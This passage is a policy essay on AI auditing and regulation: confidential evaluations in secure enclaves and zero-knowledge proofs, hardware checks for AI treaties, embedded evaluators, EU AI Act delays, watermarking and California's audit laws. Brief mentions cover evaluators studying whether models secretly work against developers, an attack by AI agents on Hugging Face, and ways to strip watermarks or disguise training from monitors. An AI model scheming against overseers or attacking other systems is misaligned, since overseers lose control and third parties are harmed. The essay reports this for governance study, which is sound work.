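6. Each party reads the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends out the agreed result and shuts down.

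The sixth step is awkward because the code may itself be a trade secret. PySyft lets a party black out some lines if a program confirms that those lines use only functions from an approved list. The list might include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

The result of an audit can also leak information. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits. A model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 160 billion bits, so smuggling out the weights as scores would take about 24 billion audits. But some secrets are much smaller. If the question is whether a military data centre has trained a very large model, a single "yes" may reveal what the government wanted to hide. Encryption cannot prevent this, so the parties have to decide what the answer may reveal when they agree on the question.

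An enclave still requires trust. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it, but this assumes that the chip has no exploitable flaws. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists several successful attacks on an earlier Intel design and notes that such systems are generally not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

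### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. It relies on mathematics, so the parties do not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

In a toy example, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. A developer has a secret number, 7, and has published 8, which is the remainder of 4⁷. It wants to prove to an inspector that it knows the secret.

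1. The developer picks a random number, 5, and sends 4⁵, which leaves 12.
2. The inspector replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The developer computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 4 repeat every eleven steps here, so it subtracts 22 and sends 4.
4. The inspector computes 4⁴, which leaves 3, and 12 × 8³, which also leaves 3. The two match, so the proof passes.

The inspector learns nothing about the 7 from the reply, because the developer mixed it with a random number. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges, and would have a 1 in 1,331 chance of passing three rounds in a row. With the much larger numbers used in practice, cheating is practically impossible.

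An AI developer would publish a fingerprint of the model's weights and prove that those weights produced a particular answer. The proof is slow because it has to account for all the arithmetic in the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If the ordinary run takes a second, a 15-minute proof takes 900 times as long. An enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computing, according to a figure that Trask and colleagues take from Nvidia, which sells the chips.

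| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the evaluator has to trust | The chip manufacturer and cloud company | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound |
| Extra computing | Under 5 per cent | Up to 15 minutes per run in the 13-billion-weight example |
| Hides the weights from the evaluator | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the questions from the developer | Yes | Not by itself, since the developer runs the model |

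Proofs for a test of 1,000 questions, at 15 minutes each, would take more than ten days on one machine. An enclave would add about three minutes if the test normally took an hour. Proving how a developer trained a model would be harder still. Ansari cites a proposal by Yonadav Shavit that rejects zero-knowledge proofs as too inefficient for this and suggests the two sides check the training on a cluster of computers they both trust.

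### What the trials showed

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined first tried an enclave audit with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in 2024. The three organisations used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. With everybody on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the other 96 per cent preparing and approving the computation.

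The trial involved no real secrets, so it tested the procedure but not whether companies would trust it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), such methods still needed to become significantly more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models.

In the 2026 trial, both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's own staff decrypted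 and judged the responses, so more than a single score left the enclave.

The technical report gives no test scores, so the trial provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is. But it shows that a large company and its evaluators could agree to put real secrets into the same enclave, though with some compromises. Google's engineers could not easily replace some proprietary code, and AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all of that code. Google also ran the cloud and the service that signed and verified the attestation. The guarantee is meant to hold unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud company was also the company under examination. That may be good enough for a voluntary trial, but a government checking on a rival would want someone else to verify the attestation.

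Larger models will be harder to audit this way. The trial used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters, but the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works.

They now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, not computing, so standard contracts and software that evaluators have already approved would save more than faster enclaves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests that the method will be especially useful for sensitive tests by government bodies. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

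A confidential test can still be a poor one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. A confidential audit can show that a model refused 95 per cent of a set of prompts, but the evaluator still has to judge whether those prompts resemble real use. An audit also covers only the model that the company submits.

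### Checking an agreement between states

Two governments that agreed to limit AI training would need to know about models that neither had submitted for testing. Ansari reviews 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI and rates how close each is to working. These are some of the main ones:

| Mechanism | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring power use | A site may contain a large AI cluster | Usable now for rough detection |
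| Classifying workloads | A cluster is probably training an AI model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| On-site inspection | What equipment is present | Usable now |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | A declared training run produced a particular model | Needs research and development |
| A sealed "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip | How much computing and which data a developer used, and that it did not do certain things | Needs research and development |
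| Approval by several parties | Every required government agreed to a training run | Speculative |

A treaty would depend most on mechanisms that do not exist yet. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for debugging and the chip's internal software can access them, so a cheating owner might tamper with them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across a chip. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to resist attackers who measure a chip's power use.

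Proof of training would work more like a financial audit. While a model trains, each chip would regularly save a fingerprint of the weights. Inspectors would later pick some chips, ask the developer to repeat short stretches of the training, and check whether the fingerprints match.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and is secretly using 100 of them for a forbidden model. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 100. If the developer is using only ten, the chance is about 26 per cent. As with detecting underground explosions, the method would catch large violations more reliably than small ones. These figures assume that every chip is on the inspectors' list and keeps an accurate log.

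Ansari cites estimates that counters on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started when the review appeared in April 2026, the counters would come into general use between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments can demand such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari warns that their dominance may end at about the same time.

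*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* and Ansari would both accept counters that an owner could defeat, as long as defeating them on thousands of chips was too expensive and left signs of tampering. Inspectors would still need permission to enter the building and look for those signs.

### Whether verification is a structural obstacle

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, thinks an international agreement to restrain AI development would fail. In *Regulating AI Development*, a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, he argues that nuclear inspection works because there are physical things to inspect (Koonin, 2026). Enriching uranium takes large factories and special materials. AI developers, by contrast, train models on chips that anyone can buy, using published methods, and can send the finished weights anywhere in seconds. He writes that, from outside, training a model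 with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster is indistinguishable from running a weather forecast.

He also argues that states tend to abandon agreements that become burdensome, and that they will not want to give up the military advantages of AI. Because AI also benefits medicine and industry, restraining it has, in his account, far more opponents than restraining nuclear weapons had. He thinks a treaty would bind open societies, whose compliance others can observe, while authoritarian states did as they liked.

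The best reply to Koonin's argument about detection draws on Ansari's review, which appeared two months earlier and does not discuss Koonin. An agreement could cover only the largest training runs, which need large clusters of advanced chips and so much electricity that the heat could reveal a hidden data centre. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy on ten kinds of model. This suggests that disguising AI training as a weather forecast, as in Koonin's example, would not always work.

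Suppose such software examines 1,000 large computing jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 other jobs. Inspectors would then have to check 68 jobs instead of 1,000. But nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work, and it needs data that a hostile government would have to agree to provide.

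Koonin's argument is stronger for smaller models. Developers can use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. Ansari concedes that if training on scattered computers keeps improving, large runs could become hard to detect within a decade. By contrast, seismic detection improved after 1958, as seismologists found better ways to recognise the same kind of explosion.

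Better verification would also weaken one political objection, that a treaty would bind only the honest side. But it would not make either side want a treaty, as the test ban's long wait for ratifications shows. Koonin himself supports narrow agreements where verification is more practical, and he cites DNA screening as a model. He would also require American developers to keep records of their safety tests and show them confidentially to a government body. Enclaves could help with this even if no rival state agreed to use them.

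### Pacing automated AI research

In July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Limits on training alone would do this poorly.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though METR put the true figure between 1.5 and 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A treaty that capped the growth of training computation might therefore have missed the change.

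A regulator who wanted to control the pace of this work would need to know how much computing a company gives to AI systems that do research. Most mechanisms in Ansari's review deal with training, and Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing the computing that finished models use. A regulator could also track the test scores of unreleased models. An enclave could take a company's secret scores and publish only how fast they were rising, but it could not detect whether the company had left out its best model, so somebody inside the company would have to check.

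### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch training, talk to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. They might notice problems that a confidential audit would miss because nobody had thought to check for them.

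That person will also learn the company's secrets, which enclaves are meant to prevent. There is then the dispute over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text.

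Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work. But the two companies already had a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company being evaluated. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work.

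METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and desks, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

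METR's November report shows how much such removals can matter. The work began before Amodei's promise and was separate from it, but gave METR unusually deep access. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors go faster. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR noted that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. An enclave might help in such cases by letting a second evaluator repeat a calculation on the secret data without seeing the data.

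OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.
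- METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed.
- Transluce, Steinhardt's organisation, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, but they fall short of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according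 to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Their complaint is understandable, but the agreements are only a first phase, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

### A law in Illinois and an accord in Washington

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires audits of AI developers, while the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House in which they pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

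There is no good evidence that progress in auditing influenced the Illinois vote. It could have helped, because legislators can more reasonably require an audit if somebody can carry one out, and METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. The evidence that enclaves helped is even weaker, because nobody had used one to audit a commercial frontier-class model before the Gemini trial, and neither Google nor OpenMined connected that trial with the Illinois law. Records of what legislators heard from auditors and companies, and of how the bill changed as a result, would be better evidence.

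The link between auditing and the accord is clearer, because Amodei and Altman had promised to admit evaluators only weeks earlier and the companies already had something to offer. NPR reported that the document signalled the government would not regulate for now, and President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The companies and the government could both present outside evaluators as an answer to public concern.

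Even without them, Congress might not have passed an audit law. The president had opposed compulsory rules well before September. Koonin notes that a December 2025 order tried to override state AI laws, and that another in June 2026 barred interpreting its voluntary testing scheme as permission for mandatory licensing. Regulation can be forestalled only if there is a credible threat of it, and at the federal level that threat was already weak. The evidence that the accord forestalled regulation would be much stronger if officials cited it as a reason to override laws like the one in Illinois.

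The accord may already have made it easier for OpenAI to keep a weaker promise than Altman's pledge of employee-level access. When OpenAI announced its agreements with the four evaluators, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge. The signatories had not specified how much evaluators would see, who would pay them or how they would report. A six-week study may therefore satisfy the accord, which sets no penalty for a company that declines to commission another.

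## AI rules that wait for standards and compliance tools

A legislature can pass a demanding rule and delay its start until companies have the technical means to obey it. The European Union considered this for the strictest parts of its AI Act, but chose later fixed dates instead. A recent legal proposal would go further and start some AI rules only once software could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Under either approach, someone has to decide when the technical means are ready, and the companies the rule would bind often help build them.

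### European standards that came late

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two classes. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives examples of each. The first class is the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, emotion recognition and credit scoring. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, medical devices and vehicles. The Act states the duties in general terms. For example, it requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy but does not specify what level is appropriate for software that ranks job applicants.

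Companies were supposed to find the details in technical standards written by two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies may use another method, but they then have to show that it is good enough.

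The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In a blog post, adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an emergency procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that did well in the public consultation could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The procedure saves time, but companies can end up relying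 on a standard with flaws that reviewers have already pointed out.

EN 18286, a standard on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was about ten weeks after the first high-risk duties had been due to start. Companies also need standards on other subjects, such as risk management, data and cybersecurity.

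### From a conditional start to fixed dates

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. The Commission warned that delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools could significantly increase companies' costs. Under its plan, the duties for high-risk AI systems would begin a set time after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available, or on a final date if it never confirmed this.

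The European Parliament and the member states' governments rejected the conditional start. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept only the final dates:

| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | Six months after confirmation, and no later than 2 December 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 |
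| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators removed the uncertainty about the start date but gave up the chance of an earlier one. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for recruitment software would have begun on 1 September 2027 if the Commission had confirmed on 1 March that the standards were ready. They will now begin three months later than that. Companies can plan for a known date, and nobody can postpone it by holding up a standard. Only another amending law, like the one the EU has now passed, could change it.

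Supporters of the delay called it realistic. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that companies should have the standards before the duties begin, because standards make it easier to turn legal requirements into working procedures. Without them, a small firm might pay consultants to interpret the Act and then pay again to redo the work when the standards arrive.

More than a hundred civil society organisations condemned the Commission's wider digital package in November 2025 as a rollback of fundamental rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies also worried about the effect on those rights and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties.

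A provision on existing products supports the critics. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment system that first goes on sale in November 2027 will be exempt, although it would have had to comply under the original timetable. If companies launch 20 such systems a month, the sixteen-month delay exempts 320. Software changes often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon, but companies will have a reason to avoid redesigning systems that need to be redesigned.

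The missing standards were a real problem, and fining companies for guessing wrongly about what the Act required would have been harsh. But in the final law, legislators present their changes as preserving the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with exempting sixteen months' worth of new systems. They could have postponed the duties without extending the exemption, for instance by requiring systems launched during the delay to comply once it ended.

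### Marking AI-generated content

The delay to the Act's duty to mark AI-generated content was much shorter. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems that went on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December 2026.

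One way to mark text is with a statistical watermark. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and several words would usually fit next. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary in half, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can work out the same halves and count how many words came from the favoured halves.

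In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will come from the favoured halves by chance, usually between 86 and 114. Suppose a watermarked text of the same length has 140, a count that fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would reach. If someone rewrites it so that only 50 words keep the watermark's bias, on average 35 of those will be favoured words, along with 75 of the other 150, for a total of 110. About 9 per cent of ordinary texts score at least that high, so a detector sensitive enough to catch the rewritten text would also flag many texts written by people. Heavy editing can also remove image watermarks, which make small changes across many pixels.

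Signed metadata is a record, attached to the file, of what software made it and when. The record includes a fingerprint of the image, and the company signs it with a secret key so that anyone can check whether the image or the record has changed. But a screenshot does not copy the record, and a missing record does not show that a photograph is real. Watermarks and signed metadata therefore work better together, since a watermark may survive a screenshot and metadata can hold more information.

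Tests in 2025 found problems with both methods and with how companies used them. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 38 per cent of 50 widely used image generators marked their images adequately. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner built UnMarker, an attack that removes image watermarks and requires no knowledge of how the developer added them. It reduced the detection rate for the most resistant watermark they tested to 43 per cent. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial, in a description they had to open.

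Marking is therefore most useful for content whose makers do not mind people knowing where it came from. A determined forger can remove the mark or use a freely available model that never adds one. Of the three tests, only the UnMarker attack reveals a technical limit that a law cannot fix. No such limit explains why some generators add no mark or some platforms ignore one, and the EU's deadline should help with the generators.

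The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" lets the duty become stricter as the methods improve, without a new law. The Omnibus takes a similar approach in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system is not intended to make such images but could foreseeably be used to do so, the provider must have reasonable safeguards. The European Union considers these adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A better filter would thus raise the standard for every provider. However, companies and regulators may disagree about what is feasible, and the companies usually know more about it.

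### Rules that start when software can do the work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes tying when a rule takes effect to the cost of complying with it. Its two authors say they disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they agree that AI will make some rules much cheaper to follow. The potential savings are large. California estimated that complying with its consumer privacy law would initially cost about $55 billion, and a study cited in the paper found that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

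AI agents could run safety tests, attack other models to find their weaknesses, watch for incidents and write the reports a law requires. They could also track changes in the law, train staff and answer regulators' questions. Many companies already sell software for this work, though the paper advises some scepticism about their claims.

Other tasks will be hard to automate. An AI agent cannot guard the door of a data centre. Some tests need people to invent attacks or try out a model. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, no software can shorten the wait. Suppose a rule costs a company $5 million a year: $2 million for testing and paperwork that AI could do, $1 million for guards and human testers, and $2 million in sales lost to the wait. If AI does the testing and paperwork for a tenth of the price, the total falls to $3.2 million, a saving of 36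 per cent.

The paper suggests that people who want AI regulation should favour rules that software can check. This would keep costs down, but it could lead legislators to regulate whatever is easiest to measure, as happened with tar and the smoking machine.

Existing laws limit costs mainly by exempting smaller developers. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and training at that scale would have cost roughly $100 million in 2023. Such a threshold does not limit compliance costs for the companies it covers. An automatability trigger would limit them by delaying the rule until software could do most of the compliance work below a set price.

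The paper illustrates this with an imaginary law against exporting certain models' weights without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that would help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to make a pathogen. The help would have to raise that person's chance of success by 50 per cent, or halve the cost, compared with using the internet alone. Assessing this now depends heavily on human experts, which a large company may be able to afford and a small one may not. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system existed which:

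- could determine whether the law covered a model;
- wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of the models outside the law and missed at most 1 per cent of those inside it;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- produced a clear summary for a person to review.

The figures are placeholders, but they are useful for seeing how such a trigger would work. At $10,000, the test would add at most 0.1 per cent to the computing bill for any covered model. Suppose companies test 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous enough for the law to cover. The software will flag 1 per cent of the 990 safe models, or about ten. It will also flag 99 per cent of the dangerous ones, which is about ten as well, so half of all flags will be false. The share depends heavily on how common dangerous models are:

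| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |

These false flags would be tolerable if experts then checked the flagged models. If each check costs $200,000 and ten models are dangerous, the 20 checks cost $4 million. With $10 million for the software, the total is $14 million, compared with $200 million for having experts assess all 1,000 models. But a small company whose safe model is one of the ten wrongly flagged could still face a $200,000 bill, because the trigger limits only the price of the software and doesn't specify who pays for the review.

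It would also be difficult to show that the software misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models. A trial would need about 300 dangerous models to establish this with 95 per cent confidence, even if the software caught every one. Researchers could create some by altering existing models, but these might be too similar to one another for a fair test. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, since the sample text leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion". An official who wanted strong evidence might have to wait until dangerous models were common, which the law was meant to prevent.

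### If the danger arrives before the tool

The paper acknowledges the main risk of a trigger: the dangerous capability may arrive before the software that makes the rule cheap to comply with. The rule would then not protect the public when protection was most needed. Whether to accept this risk depends on how a legislature weighs the harm of regulating too late against the cost of regulating too early.

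Suppose a rule costs industry 10 units a month when people do the testing and would prevent 30 units of harm a month if dangerous models existed. Software to do the testing is two years away. If the danger is already here, waiting for the software gives up a net benefit of 20 units a month, or 480 in total. If the danger will arrive only after the software does, waiting saves 240 units of unnecessary testing. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that the danger is already here is below one-third. A rule against helping people make pathogens might prevent far more than 30 units of harm a month, in which case even a small chance that the danger is already here would justify starting at once.

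Triggers are therefore better suited to paperwork requirements than to rules against catastrophic harm. A legislature could reasonably delay a detailed reporting duty until software could fill in the forms. For a rule against a rare but catastrophic harm, it could require the few largest developers to do human testing from the start, and extend the rule to smaller developers when the trigger is met. The paper does not propose this combination, but it would keep most of the benefit for small companies without leaving the riskiest models unregulated.

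### Who could delay the tool

According to the paper, a trigger should encourage investment because software companies would know that a market for compliance tools is coming. This is plausible for an independent company, but its customers would be AI developers, who don't have to buy the tool until it has succeeded and brought the rule into force. A developer that dislikes the rule could refuse to help build the tool, much as DuPont stopped work on CFC substitutes when it no longer expected regulation. A technology-forcing rule gives developers a reason to look for a solution, because its deadline applies whether or not the industry has found one.

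Developers would have a lot of influence, because tool builders may need their most capable models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* describes METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation used a model from the same family as those in the attack, and about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's systems, which OpenAI chose to provide for free. A developer might not help in this way if it expected the result to trigger a costly law.

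A Secretary of Commerce who opposed the law could also delay making the finding by repeatedly asking for more evidence, and critics would find it hard to prove that this was unreasonable. A company with the only suitable tool could keep its price just above $10,000, perhaps because it was also a developer and preferred to have no rule.

The Commission's abandoned proposal had a remedy for all three, because its duties would have begun by a final date even if the standards never came. Under such a deadline, developers gain less by refusing to help build a tool, and once it passes they will want the tool because it makes compliance cheaper. Public money would help too. The paper suggests subsidising computing for toolmakers, building shared datasets, promising in advance to buy successful tools, and giving toolmakers early access to restricted models.

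### Approval as legal protection

Once a tool exists, a government could reward companies for using it. The paper suggests that regulators might inspect such companies less often, or presume they have obeyed the law unless evidence shows otherwise. A stronger version would treat proper use of an approved tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would defeat a negligence lawsuit. These are forms of safe harbour, legal protection for firms that follow an approved procedure. The EU's presumption of conformity is a mild example.

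A safe harbour gives companies a reason to adopt a good procedure quickly. But it can also protect a company that games the procedure, or one that follows it while ignoring a danger it does not cover. The paper therefore proposes denying protection to firms that gave the tool misleading information, and asking for evidence that the tool improved safety in practice. It also suggests waiting until several approved suppliers compete, so that no single supplier can charge whatever it likes for legal protection.

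California considered a strong safe harbour before settling on a very weak one. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally let the state's attorney general choose private organisations to certify AI systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have given near-total immunity from claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

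Supporters said that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency. But according to the committee's analysis, certifiers would compete for clients and might lower their standards to attract them. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot sue the company or the developer. Business groups opposed the bill too, partly because its terms were vague and its certification bodies might exclude industry.

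Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on an extra safeguard that reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 to 2 per cent. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, the safeguard saves it $3 million on average and is worth buying. The last column below uses two invented figures, assuming that a presumption of care halves the developer's expected payment and that a favourable audit reduces it by a tenth.

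| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit | Average saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional | $0 |
| Changes agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care unless evidence shows otherwise | $1.5 million |
| Signed in September 2026 | The audit is relevant but does not decide the case | $2.7 million |

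The developer would buy the safeguard to avoid liability only under the final version. Under the earlier versions, it would buy it only if the certifier required it, so safety would depend on certifiers being at least as demanding as the courts.

### What California finally passed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a related bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but their pay cannot depend on the result. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law includes neither the commission nor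 those standards. Instead, the agency will convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

SB 813 does not require developers to have audits, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The law also does not make a company liable solely for missing one of its standards. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards.

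The binding duties in AB 1405 fall on auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of whether an AI system's controls meet state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work or take on a client if another business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic could raise questions about its independence if Accenture wanted to audit Anthropic under the law. Auditors must also tell the client what they could not examine, suggest remedies for the problems they find where appropriate, and keep their evidence for at least ten years.

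Certification adds no duties for developers and reduces their liability only a little. It could sometimes increase their liability, since a victim's lawyer might use an audit report to show that the company knew about a fault and did not fix it. Developers have less reason to seek certification than under the original bill, though it may still help them win customers or government contracts. If California later makes audits compulsory, as Illinois has done with SB 315, it will already have a register of auditors and rules for their independence.
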